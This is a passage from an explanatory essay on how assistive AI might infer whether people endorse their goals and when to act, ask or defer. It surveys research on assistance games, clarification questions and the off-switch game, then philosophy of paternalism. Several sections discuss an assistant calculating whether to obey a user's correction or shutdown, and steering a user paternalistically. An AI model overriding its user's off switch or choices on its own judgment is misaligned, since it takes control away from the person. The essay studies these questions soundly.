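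Kleinberg and colleagues concede part of Brown's point. They say that conclusions drawn from breaks or autoplay rest on a designer's intuition about what those features do, and "cannot be inferred from data alone". Their model shows how behaviour can reveal a conflict once we assume which system's preferences the person endorses. Brown is right that this assumption has to come from something other than behaviour, and asking people is the most natural way to get it, provided that the observer also models how they answer.

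### Training a system by resisting it

People sometimes try to correct a recommender by ignoring things they would enjoy, so that it will learn what they really want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses what this requires of users. In its model, a user's reflective system decides whether to engage with an item, their fast system decides for how long, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts the user will engage with longest.

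One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person listens to twelve songs when they accept the singer's music and three when they accept calm music. If they always accept calm music, the algorithm gets more listening on average by offering the singer, as long as they accept that offer more than 3/12, or 25 percent, of the time. Each time they refuse, they miss some music they would have enjoyed.

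Shirali defines the burden of alignment as the shortest planning horizon at which steering the algorithm is worthwhile for a user. Users who plan at least this far ahead can align the algorithm with their interests, while the rest end up serving its objective. The outcome also depends on other users, because the algorithm starts from what people in general seem to want and has to infer which kind of user it is interacting with.

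A small, costly signal can greatly reduce the burden. In Shirali's model, this can be an extra click on a button that brings no other benefit. The user can click to signal an objection to the algorithm without having to leave. Suppose each refusal lowers the user's utility by 1, and five refusals would raise the utility of every later session by 0.5. The user would need ten later sessions to break even. If clicking a button had the same effect but lowered utility by only 0.5, one later session would be enough.

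Shirali's results are mathematical, and they assume that users can stick to a strategy and that the algorithm correctly infers it. Real people and systems will often not meet these assumptions. Even so, the analysis gives a reason not to treat acceptance as consent. A user who keeps listening to the singer may endorse it, or may just have found retraining the system too much effort. Refusals are also ambiguous, since an observer who takes a fan's refusals at face value will wrongly conclude that the fan dislikes the singer.

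A system that makes people prove what they endorse by repeatedly resisting temptation is poorly designed. The requirement is hardest on people who look least far ahead, and impatience is one reason someone might need help.

### Combining sources that disagree

Kleinberg and colleagues say it is an open question how best to merge engagement data with other evidence. An observer who simply multiplies the likelihoods gets a single number, which can hide contradictions between the sources. The following procedure is one way to prevent this.

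1. Write down which reading of endorsement each source bears on, and keep a separate result for each reading.
2. Give each source a likelihood that includes its own faults, such as social pressure for stated aims or rationalisation for ratings. Where possible, estimate these from cases with a known answer.
3. Count repeated evidence only as often as it is independent. If each of twenty clicks in one evening favours the donut by 1.2 to 1, together they favour it by 38 to 1 and drown out a careful answer worth 9 to 1. If they all came from one impulse, they are worth only 1.2 to 1.
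4. Calculate the result from each source alone, then from all of them together, and then with each one left out.
5. Where sources conflict, list the explanations and look for an observation that would distinguish them.

For Alice, the evidence from earlier in this section gives:

| Evidence | Reading | Odds for the cafe | Probability of the cafe from this alone | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
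| Orders the cafe meal in the morning | Advance choice | 3.4 to 1 | 0.77 | An easy promise |
| Tells colleagues she wants the cafe | Frankfurt's | 1.7 to 1 | 0.63 | Social pressure |
| Says after eating the donut that she is glad | Hindsight | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | Rationalisation |

Multiplying the odds gives a probability of 0.59 for the cafe. On its own, that figure looks like mild support and hides that Alice seems to favour the cafe beforehand and the donut afterwards. An observer with no evidence would report 0.5, and so would an observer with two strong sources that cancelled out, but only the second would know there was a disagreement to explain. The assistant should therefore report the whole table along with the combined figure.

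None of the rows tests what Alice would endorse if she had full information. To get evidence of this, the observer could tell her something relevant that she may not know, such as what is in the donuts, and see whether her answers change.

We would expect her to behave differently under each explanation. If she changed her mind over lunch, she should order a donut tomorrow morning. If she is rationalising, her enthusiasm should be greatest just after she has eaten one and fade by the following week. If she named the cafe only to impress her colleagues, she may give a different answer on an anonymous form. Whether these checks are worth doing depends on what the assistant might do with the answer.

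Some disagreements between sources will remain even after every check. Alice may order the cafe meal each morning, eat a donut at noon, and a week later still be sincerely glad she ate it. In that case the sources are accurate, and what she endorses depends on when someone asks her. The observer should report this and say who decides which time counts.

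## Deciding whether to act, ask or hold back

An assistant that has inferred what Alice wants still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a phone app can send her to the cafe by another street. If this is the right help, it makes her better off by G. If it is the wrong help, perhaps because she really wanted a donut or was on her way to post a letter, it makes her worse off by L. Doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that the help is right, acting is worth

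pG − (1 − p)L

on average, which is more than 0 when

p > L / (G + L)

Eric Horvitz analysed thresholds of this kind in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for software that can act on a guess about what its user wants, ask first or do nothing.

If wrong help does as much harm as right help does good, the probability threshold for acting is 0.5. If the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 0.9. An app that assigns a probability of 0.8 to the goal it inferred should therefore act in the first case but not in the second.

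Suppose, with invented numbers, that G = 4 and L = 6, so the threshold is 0.6. The app estimates a probability of 0.88 that Alice is heading for the cafe. If only her goal mattered, acting would be worth 0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 6 = 2.8, and the app should act. But the help is right only if she also endorses going to the cafe. If the probability of that is 0.65, given that the cafe is her goal, the help is right with probability 0.88 × 0.65 = 0.572. Acting is then worth 0.572 × 4 − 0.428 × 6 = −0.28, so the app should leave her alone unless it can ask.

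### What a question is worth

Suppose the app can ask Alice whether she wants this help, and that she always answers correctly. It then helps her when the help is right and does nothing when it is wrong. If the question costs her c in time and annoyance, asking is worth

pG − c

With c = 0.5, this comes to 0.572 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.79, which is better than acting or doing nothing.

The value of information is how much the answer improves the decision, before subtracting the burden of asking. If the app would otherwise have done nothing, the answer adds an expected gain of pG. If it would otherwise have acted, the answer avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)L. The value of information is the smaller of these two amounts. In this example, it peaks at 2.4 when p = 0.6, the threshold for acting. At p = 0.5, where the app is most uncertain, it is only 2.

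The figure of 0.65 for endorsement is the least certain number in the calculation, so it makes sense to vary it.

| Chance that she endorses the goal | Probability that the help is right | Value of acting | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.264 | −3.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.440 | −1.60 | 1.26 |
| 0.65 | 0.572 | −0.28 | 1.79 |
| 0.80 | 0.704 | 1.04 | 2.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.792 | 1.92 | 2.67 |

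The value of acting changes sign when the chance of endorsement is about 0.68, but asking is better than both alternatives in every row. Asking would be better even if the app were certain that Alice endorsed her goal, because a 12 percent chance of having the wrong goal reduces the expected value by 0.72, and the question reduces it by only 0.5. With these stakes, the designer doesn't need a precise estimate of endorsement to decide that the app should ask, but this conclusion depends heavily on Alice's answer being correct.

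### When the answer may be wrong

Suppose Alice says yes with probability a if the help is right and with probability b if it is wrong, and the app does what she says. Asking is then worth

p × a × G − (1 − p) × b × L − c

If a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, asking is worth 1.30 instead of 1.79. It is worth even less under the social pressure from the earlier example, where Alice gives the respectable answer with probability s whatever she really wants. With s = 0.5, a rises to 0.95 and b to 0.55, and the value of asking falls to 0.26. Once s is above about 0.63, the app does better by leaving her alone. A yes would still raise the probability that the help is right, but not by enough to outweigh the interruption and the mistakes.

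Even a truthful answer may not be useful enough to justify asking. Suppose the app asks only "Are you going to the cafe?" and Alice always answers correctly. A yes makes her goal certain, but the chance that she endorses it is still 0.65, so acting is worth 0.65 × 4 − 0.35 × 6 = 0.5. She says yes 88 percent of the time, so the question adds 0.44 on average, which is less than the 0.5 subtracted for asking it. A reliable question about endorsement alone would be worth 1.32 after that subtraction, because her endorsement is more uncertain than her goal.

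### Acting without asking

Most recent work on assistants of this kind uses an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a game in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. Both act in the same environment, and the assistant learns about the reward function from what the person does. The assistant has a reason to learn because its success depends on the person's actual reward function, not on whether the person approves of each action. Once a designer has chosen a model of how the person behaves, the game becomes a planning problem for the assistant alone, with the reward function hidden.

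In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant called CLIPS for a version of the problem where the person can also speak. It works in the same kind of maze of doors, keys and gems as the earlier tests of bad planning. A player might ask for the red key when there are three red keys. CLIPS assumes that the player has a plan for both of them, and that the player carries out their own part and sometimes describes a few of the next steps aloud. A language model estimates how likely the player's words would be under each plan, and inverse planning does the same for their moves.

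CLIPS updates its beliefs about the player's goal using only what the player says and does, and ignores its own behaviour. If it had stood still so far and treated this as part of the player's plan, it would conclude that the player wants a gem they can reach without help.

CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals the player might have. In 30 problems with four possible gems, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. The average was 0.55 using only the player's words and 0.31 using only the moves. The average for 100 human participants was 0.67. Assistants that relied on words alone took 1.26 times as many steps to reach the goal, and those that relied on moves alone took 1.68 times as many.

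CLIPS can sometimes help without knowing the goal. In one problem, the player asks it to unlock a red door, and there are two. It unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems the player might want. But CLIPS can't ask which gem the player is after, an ability Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave to later work. It also compares actions as if it were going to know the goal from the next step onwards, so it assigns no value to finding out.

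AssistanceZero deals with a much larger set of goals. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, following one of around 10^400 possible blueprints, and the assistant can't see which one. Each correct block adds 1 to the shared reward and each incorrect block subtracts 1. If we ignore the effect on later moves, the assistant should therefore place a block when it is more than 50 percent sure the block is correct.

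A standard trial-and-error learning method produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues think it learned to avoid placing blocks because most of those it placed early in training were wrong. It held back because it predicted badly, not because it had worked out that holding back was best. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the blueprint and the person's next action, and plans with those predictions. With a simulated partner, it reduced the partner's building actions from about 200 to 158 and built 27 percent of the house itself.

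The choice of simulated partner matters because the assistant learns to help that partner. Models that built as efficiently as possible predicted real people's actions poorly. The best model trained only to imitate people predicted their actions well but built too slowly, finishing 41 percent of a house in ten minutes when real people finished 80 percent. Adding some planning to the imitation raised this to 75 percent, and the researchers used a partner of this kind to train the assistant for their study with real people.

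Participants in that study needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest. This is good evidence that inferring goals can help real people, although the researchers had assigned the blueprints, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted.

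### Deciding when to ask

A robot that helps someone cook could ask about every step, but the person would soon wish they were cooking alone. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose a method called BALI that compares the robot's uncertainty with the cost of interrupting. It asks a question when

−Σ_g p(g) log p(g) > C(t) log n

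The left-hand side is the entropy of the robot's beliefs, which is 0 when it is certain of the dish and log n when all n candidate dishes are equally likely. C(t) is the penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls to a minimum. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.88 to one dish and 0.12 to another, the entropy is 53 percent of its maximum, so the robot asks once C(t) falls below 0.53.

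It then picks the question that should reduce the entropy most. For example, asking whether the dish should be warm or chilled separates oatmeal from a fruit parfait.

Ghose and colleagues tested BALI on 967 simulated meals, without giving the robot a list of recipes to choose from. Using a small language model and asking no questions, the robot took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps per meal. When it asked roughly two questions per meal, this fell to 4.1, and its best guess was correct 75.2 percent of the time, up from 57.5 percent. The simulated cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds. The tests with a real robot were three trials with members of the research group.

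The rule for when to ask does not include G or L, so it treats a 12 percent chance of the wrong dish the same whether the mistake would waste a tomato or cause an allergic reaction. A designer could set a lower interruption cost for dangerous tasks, but would then be choosing by hand what a value-of-information calculation would determine for each decision.

One of the methods that BALI outperformed learns from conversation alone. In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) have a language model play a person with each possible goal, and use the probability it gives to the user's words as the likelihood. They also include a person with no specified goal. If the user's words are most probable for this person, the program adds new goals to its list. This option works like "somewhere else" for Alice's unexpected errands, and an assistant could also use it as a signal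 to hold back. However, the program asks a question in every round without considering the burden of asking.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, base the decision on the value of information. When their assistant, REVOIR, gets an ambiguous request, it goes through these steps:

1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
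2. It proposes several questions, and for each one simulates how a user with each possible meaning would answer.
3. After each simulated answer, it updates its beliefs and estimates how good its response would then be.
4. It asks the best question if the average result, minus the cost to the user of reading and answering, is better than the value of responding now.

A question can reduce uncertainty about a person's goal without being worth asking. Suppose Alice is equally likely to be going to the cafe or to the bookshop next door, and the app can only warn her that the road ahead is closed. Asking where she is going would remove all the app's uncertainty about her goal, but the question has no value because the app would give the same warning either way.

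The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that valued information for its own sake. One test used ambiguous factual questions and gave both assistants a small language model and a generous word budget. REVOIR asked 5.6 questions on average and scored 0.553 out of 1 for the correctness of its final answers, while the other version asked 9.1 and scored 0.536. The difference in correctness is small, so the clearer benefit is that users had fewer questions to answer.

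REVOIR did better in simulated cooking tasks, where the user had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. When it had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked, which suggests that that assistant made poor use of the answers.

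If the user can easily correct a mistake, it is often better to act first. In the example of Alice and the app, reducing L from 6 to 1 lowers the threshold for acting from 0.6 to 0.2. Acting is then worth 0.572 × 4 − 0.428 × 1 = 1.86, slightly more than the 1.79 for asking. REVOIR makes this kind of adjustment. When users could correct its answers, it asked 2.6 questions per conversation instead of 5.6 and received 1.3 corrections, with about the same correctness. With the tightest word budget, though, the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

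General-purpose reasoning models didn't make the same adjustment. When the researchers let GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer, it asked very few questions. They think it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer to the question as it stood.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested users who sometimes gave replies such as "I don't remember exactly." REVOIR still performed well, although its user model didn't account for such replies. But unhelpful replies are a much easier problem than false ones, because they don't mislead the assistant. Language models simulated the users in all these tests, and the researchers say testing with real people is an important next step.

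REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. Asking about Alice's goal alone is worth −0.06 after a penalty of 0.5 for asking, so an assistant using REVOIR would reject the question. If it could follow a yes with a reliable question about endorsement, with the same penalty, the two questions together would be worth 1.35.

### Why these assistants leave out endorsement

None of these systems represents endorsement separately from intent. CLIPS infers which gem the player wants, AssistanceZero infers a blueprint, BALI infers a dish, and REVOIR infers what the user meant. Ghose and colleagues assume the person's goal stays fixed and leave poor decisions by the person to future work. Ma and colleagues point out that people can be biased, short-sighted or unaware of their own rewards, but their program still infers only a goal.

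The omission is visible in REVOIR's formulas, which use a single variable, θ, for the user's intent. One formula, π(action | situation, θ), gives the probability of what the user says or does, and another, G(result, θ), measures how good the result is for the user. Because both use the same θ, whatever explains the user's behaviour also counts as what is good for them.

A designer could represent endorsement by using two variables, g for the goal that guides behaviour and e for the goal the person endorses. The formulas would become π(action | situation, g) and G(result, e), linked by P(e | g), the probability that the person endorses e when pursuing g. Alice has a 0.65 probability of endorsing the cafe when she is heading for it. Watching her walk would mostly update the estimate of g, while evidence of a commitment device or repeated regret would update the estimate of e. The designer would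 also have to state the normative assumption behind P(e | g), which current systems leave implicit by setting e equal to g.

Another option is to let θ stand for what the person endorses and put temptation into the model of how they act. An assistance game allows this because it doesn't require the person to act well. But AssistanceZero's model of people came from recordings in which the researchers knew the blueprint. A similar model of Alice would require recordings of her lunches labelled with what she endorsed each time.

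The omission does little harm for many tasks. Someone who asks for a fork at dinner almost certainly endorses having one, so P(e | g) is close to 1. The omission matters more for an assistant that orders food, manages screen time or recommends videos, because people often pursue goals in these areas that they would rather not have.

### Letting the person overrule the assistant

Instead of asking a question, the app could announce what it is about to do and let Alice stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied this choice in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person who can either let it act or switch it off. Acting is worth U to the person, who knows what U is, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's options are worth

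- E[U] if it acts at once;
- 0 if it switches itself off;
- E[max(U, 0)] if it waits and the person always decides correctly.

Waiting can't be worse than the alternatives, because it loses nothing and the person reliably allows the action when U is positive and stops it otherwise. If U is 4 with probability 0.572 and −6 otherwise, acting has an expected value of −0.28 and waiting has an expected value of 2.29. The benefit disappears if the robot is certain of U, since it then has nothing to learn from the person's decision.

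The result also depends on how rational the robot takes the person to be. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

4p(1 − ε) − 6(1 − p)ε

A robot with p = 0.88 should wait only if it estimates ε to be below about 0.17. With p = 0.97, the estimate has to be below about 0.04. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable a person must be for it to have a reason to defer to them.

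This is a serious problem for an assistant that models temptation. If Alice switches off the rerouting just as she reaches the donut shop, the assistant may conclude that she is giving in and that her decision is an error. But she may have changed her mind for a good reason, or never have wanted the cafe. An assistant that calculates whether to obey her therefore relies on the same normative assumption as one that calculates what she wants. A designer can avoid this by making the off switch work regardless of the calculation, though Alice could then sometimes stop help that she would later have been glad of.

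A robot that never ignores an instruction can still leave the person with no way to correct it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. They have built a tower of two blocks, which could become either of two possible shapes. One shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

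Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot initially gives this shape a probability of only 0.2. The person places a block at the side. A perfectly rational builder who wanted this shape would always make that move, while one who wanted the other shape would make it half the time. The robot's probability for the correct shape therefore rises to

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

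The probability of the correct shape is still less than one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. Starting with a block on top would also have led the person to the wrong shape. Assuming the person is more rational doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes perfect rationality. The same thing happens whenever the initial probability of the correct shape is below one third.

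Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat each move as partly a message. Someone who wanted a block on top would put it there first, because that would leave even a simple robot in no doubt. So a person who starts by placing a block at the side shows that they want the other shape. If the person is perfectly rational and reasons this way, the robot becomes certain of the correct shape after one move, whatever it believed before.

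The remedy can fail when the person is less rational. In the same example, we can give the simple robot that the person imagines a β of 1. If the person's own β is also 1, the probability of the correct shape after the first move is only 0.31, and the robot still builds the wrong one. If the person's β is 5, the probability is 0.71 and the robot builds the right one.

Earlier researchers had worried that robots that treat every action as a deliberate message would misread people who don't intend to send one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that these robots respond more to what the person does, which gives the person more control even when the model is inaccurate. This seems right for the blocks, but they tested it only in calculations with two shapes. The approach may also work badly when a person is tempted. Such a robot would take Alice's turn towards the donut shop as a clear request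 for a donut. She could easily correct it in the moment, but it would follow her momentary choices even more closely than a robot that doesn't treat actions as messages.

### Giving advice that someone can follow

The gain G depends on what the person does after the assistant has helped. Chess is good for studying this because the goal is known and computers can evaluate almost any position. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that can occasionally replace a player's move with a better one. The move recommended by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, may not be the best replacement, because it may lead to a position that Stockfish can play well but the player can't.

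Suppose, with invented numbers, that Stockfish's move gives a player a 95 percent chance of winning if they find the difficult moves that have to follow, and a 10 percent chance if they don't. If they find those moves 40 percent of the time, their overall chance of winning is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44. A simpler move gives them an 80 percent chance if they follow it up correctly, which they do 90 percent of the time, and a 30 percent chance otherwise. Their overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75, so the simpler move is better advice for this player, although Stockfish would do better with its own move.

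Narayanan and colleagues compare moves using

Δ(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s)

V_H(s) is the result this player can expect from position s without help. Q_H(s, a) is the result they can expect if the assistant makes move a and the player carries on alone. If the assistant can step in only once, the best move in any position is the one with the highest Q_H, and the best time to step in is when Δ is largest. If it can step in several times, these rules are only approximate, because later help also changes what happens after the move.

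To estimate these values, the researchers trained a model on 256 million positions from online games by players of very different strengths. The model accounts for a player's rating, so it can recommend different moves to a beginner and an expert in the same position. In simulations where the assistant could step in only a few times, the model's advice led to better results than Stockfish's at every skill level.

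They also ran an experiment in which 20 people played 600 games. The assistant's moves significantly improved the results of weaker and intermediate players. Strong players did about as well with the assistant's moves as with Stockfish's, as we would expect if strong players are better able to follow up on Stockfish's ideas. Twenty people is a small group to divide by skill, but the study supports the idea that good advice depends on who will carry it out. The model scores only the result of the game, not what the player would have learned from a difficult move.

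An app guiding Alice to the cafe has to make the same choice. The direct route past the donut shop is shorter than the detour, so it is better for someone who will keep walking. But in the earlier model of a naive planner, Alice has only a 3 percent chance of getting past the shop, so the app should suggest the detour.

Her later choices also affect whether the app should suggest anything. Suppose the only other street goes past a bakery, where she would give in to temptation half the time. A correct suggestion would then gain her 2 on average instead of 4. If a wrong suggestion still loses her 6, the threshold for acting rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

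## Judging whether an inferred goal justifies an intervention

Suppose the app is 97 percent sure that rerouting Alice would leave her better off, which easily passes its threshold for acting. A friend who was just as sure might still hesitate to steer her without telling her, because it is up to Alice where she eats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) lists three conditions for treating someone paternalistically: the act interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only reason for it is the person's own good. A calculation of expected benefit addresses only the third condition.

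A designer could add the missing conditions to the calculation. In the earlier example, the help was right with probability 0.572. If there is an even chance that Alice would accept being rerouted without being told when the help is right, the probability that it is both right and acceptable to her falls to 0.286. The lower probability is a useful warning, but the calculation treats permission as a hidden fact about Alice, when it is mostly something she can give or refuse.

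### From the unsafe bridge to the donut shop

John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he accepted that anyone may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. Mill argued that the man can be turned back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the water.

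In inverse planning terms, a rescuer who stops someone from walking onto an unsafe bridge infers that the walker wants to reach the other side, falsely believes the bridge will hold, and wants even more to stay alive. If only one person in a thousand would knowingly step onto such a bridge, stopping the walker will almost always serve the walker's own aim. The inference is strong because nearly everyone wants to stay alive, and the walker's steps add little evidence.

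The interference can also be brief. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the walker speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him. Under soft paternalism, bystanders may hold him until they find out whether he knows the bridge is dangerous. If he knows and still wants to cross, they must let him go, even if he means to kill himself.

When the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks others should just warn the man and let him decide, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Alice's lunch is more like the risky bridge, but she already knows how eating a donut would affect her plans, so the app has nothing to warn her about.

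Mill makes exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for states of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". If a hungry person who smells fresh donuts were in such a state, the exception would cover a large share of all meals, and Mill's remarks on drink suggest that he would not accept this. He rejects taxing alcohol merely to make it harder to get, because such a tax differs only in degree from a ban. He also rejects limiting the number of beer-houses to reduce temptation, because this inconveniences everyone for the sake of those who drink too much, and because it treats working people like children. An app that steers only Alice avoids the objection about inconveniencing everyone, but not the one about treating people like children.

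Joel Feinberg developed Mill's exceptions into a fuller theory. In *Legal Paternalism* (1971), he prefers to read Mill as giving each person sovereignty over their own life, like a country's over its territory, so that interference is a kind of trespass even if it does the person good. Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes Feinberg's conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it needs to intervene briefly to find out whether the conduct is voluntary.

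Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg's later view that a choice is less voluntary if it results from coercion, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, faulty reasoning or a lack of careful thought. The greater and less reversible the harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be before others must respect it. A hasty choice to eat a donut may therefore be voluntary enough to respect, while an equally hasty choice to borrow against one's house is not. Gerald Dworkin sets stricter limits on paternalism. According to an article in Philosophy Now, he accepts it only for decisions that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible, which excludes the choice of a single lunch.

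Soft paternalism suits an assistant in one respect, because the assistant judges how Alice is choosing and lets her decide what she ought to want. But a model of her behaviour can't show by itself that a choice is involuntary. A dual-system model attributes her choice of the donut to the fast system, while the swapped version attributes the same choice to her considered preference. The assistant needs other evidence, such as signs that she is drunk, that someone is pressuring her, or that she has misread the price.

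Arneson points out that people sometimes voluntarily act against their settled values, and that those values may include a liking for impetuous decisions. So when someone departs from a goal, even one they endorse, this doesn't prove that their choice was involuntary. An assistant built on inverse planning is especially likely to mistake such a choice for an involuntary one, because it would look for departures from the inferred goal.

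Arneson also argues that the right against paternalism can't be absolute. A seat-belt law barely reduces a driver's control over their life and may save that life, while a government that dictates nearly every choice on religious grounds takes away almost all control. He considers it fanatical to insist on the right when the interference is slight and the harm enormous. A strict cut-off for voluntariness also has odd results. If we could score voluntariness from 0 to 1 and set the cut-off at 0.7, preventing harm would be a full reason to stop someone at 0.69 and no reason at 0.71.

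These are good objections to an absolute rule, but they do little to justify the app intervening in someone's choice of lunch, because one donut does not do enormous harm. Feinberg's rule was also mainly about criminal law. He accepted that a government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, and suggesting a detour is a milder intervention than a tax.

### Helping people by their own standards

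Thaler and Sunstein's test is whether a nudge leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". They also argue convincingly that a designer can't stay neutral, because the options have to be presented in some way. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and an app that lists places for lunch has to list one first. But this doesn't make every way of steering people acceptable.

Classifying an intervention as a nudge isn't enough to justify it, because the category is too broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein counts reminders, GPS devices and default rules as nudges, but also subliminal messages that urge people to eat healthy food. Franklin and colleagues cite Colburn's argument that subliminal influence interferes with autonomy because people can't understand why they have the preferences it gives them. Someone who receives a subliminal message can't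 question it as they could a reminder, because they don't notice it.

Means paternalists try to interfere only when people are mistaken about how to reach their own ends. They may make a driver wear a seat belt if the driver prefers safety to convenience, but they must let a motorcyclist ride without a helmet if the motorcyclist really prefers the wind in their hair to safety. Inverse planning seems well suited to this approach because it infers the ends that the corrected means should serve.

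Most people have several ends. Alice wants both health and pleasure, and the donut is a good means to pleasure but a poor means to health. To call it a mistake, an observer would have to know how much pleasure she would give up for how much health. She may never have settled this, because in ordinary life she can have some of each. If she hasn't, more evidence won't reveal the answer. A more modest paternalism would promote only what helps with almost any end, such as savings and basic health care. This may be sensible public policy, but it rests on what is generally useful, so it doesn't support the claim that an app is serving Alice's endorsed goal.

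Krautwurm and Wichardt (2025), in *Preferences, goals and implications for paternalism*, try to justify intervention by putting goals in a hierarchy. Terminal goals, such as a long and healthy life or social connection, are at the top. Instrumental goals, such as eating healthily, are below them, and people use these because it is too hard to work out how each action affects a whole life. The situation determines which instrumental goals matter most at the moment of choice. In their example, Alfons usually eats well but has fast food with friends to avoid standing out.

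An intervener who accepts this account doesn't have to call Alfons irrational. Joining his friends may have been his best option at that table, but he might be better off if healthy eating were more acceptable in his circle. Krautwurm and Wichardt argue that a person's behaviour over a long period, in many contexts, reveals their terminal goals, so steering the person towards that pattern imposes no outside values. They trust a calm moment of reflection little more than any other moment, because it is one more context and people may use it to tell a flattering story about themselves.

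Averaging behaviour over many contexts works better for rare lapses than for frequent ones, so it is least reliable for the people who most need help. Suppose Alice endorses going to the cafe but gives in to donuts on four working days out of five. An assistant that averaged her behaviour would infer that she prefers donuts and steer her away from the cafe. It would also infer that Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug.

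The hierarchy also does not resolve conflicts between terminal goals. Alfons's record shows that he pursues both health and friendship, but not whether the burger was a lapse in pursuing health or a way of pursuing friendship. Krautwurm and Wichardt accept that people weigh their goals differently and that an intervener may misjudge the pattern. They add that people may resent the interference because they believe they are choosing well at the time. They conclude that paternalism can work in theory but is hard in practice.

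Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational chooser, would give up the search for a correct ranking. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people have an interest in the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. On this view, Alice is the same responsible person when she plans lunch and when she stands at the shop door, and an observer has no right to favour what she wants at one time over what she wants at the other.

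This is a good answer for someone like Mary, who is content with whichever health plan is the default. It is less convincing for someone who resists donuts only with effort, because an extra opportunity makes their day harder. A defender of opportunity could reply that people should be free to remove options for themselves. The app would then offer Alice a way to block the donut shop but would never block it on its own.

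### Actual and hypothetical consent

Some philosophers argue that paternalism is justified when people would agree to it if they were well informed and suitably motivated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we might accept seat-belt laws, for example, because we know we give too little weight to future benefits. We might also accept brief interventions to prevent suicide, lasting long enough to find out whether the person is suffering from depression.

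An inverse planner seems well placed to predict whether Alice would agree, but its prediction doesn't count as her agreement. Similarly, being sure that a neighbour would lend you their car doesn't entitle you to take it. David Enoch (2017) distinguishes two values within autonomy to explain why the prediction might still matter. One is sovereignty, which means having the final say over one's own life, and only actual consent respects it. The other is living in line with one's deepest commitments, and what a person would consent to is relevant to that. Doctors can respect only the second value when a patient is unconscious, but Alice is awake and holding a phone, so the app can ask her.

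Alice can also consent in advance, as people do with commitment devices. Feinberg's view allows this because it gives a person authority over their own future. On Monday, Alice could tell the app to hide donut offers until Friday, and on Wednesday the app could rely on her request as well as its inference. Mill sets a limit on such commitments. He thinks the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give up freedom altogether. A reasonable arrangement for lunch might let Alice cancel the block with a day's notice, so that the temptation has time to pass but a real change of mind can still take effect.

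An adviser's financial interest also matters. Mill holds that people may generally advise others to do anything people are free to do, but he is unsure whether this applies when advisers profit from what they recommend. If the cafe pays the app a commission, Alice has good reason to distrust the app's confidence that she endorses the cafe.

### How people intervene for others

People can favour their own tastes when intervening in others' choices, even if they have nothing to gain. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, an experimental study by Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), some participants could restrict others' choices, for example by removing impatient options. Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, reports that these participants tended to intervene in the direction of their own preferences, though they left the other person some freedom to choose. This pattern is known as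 projective paternalism.

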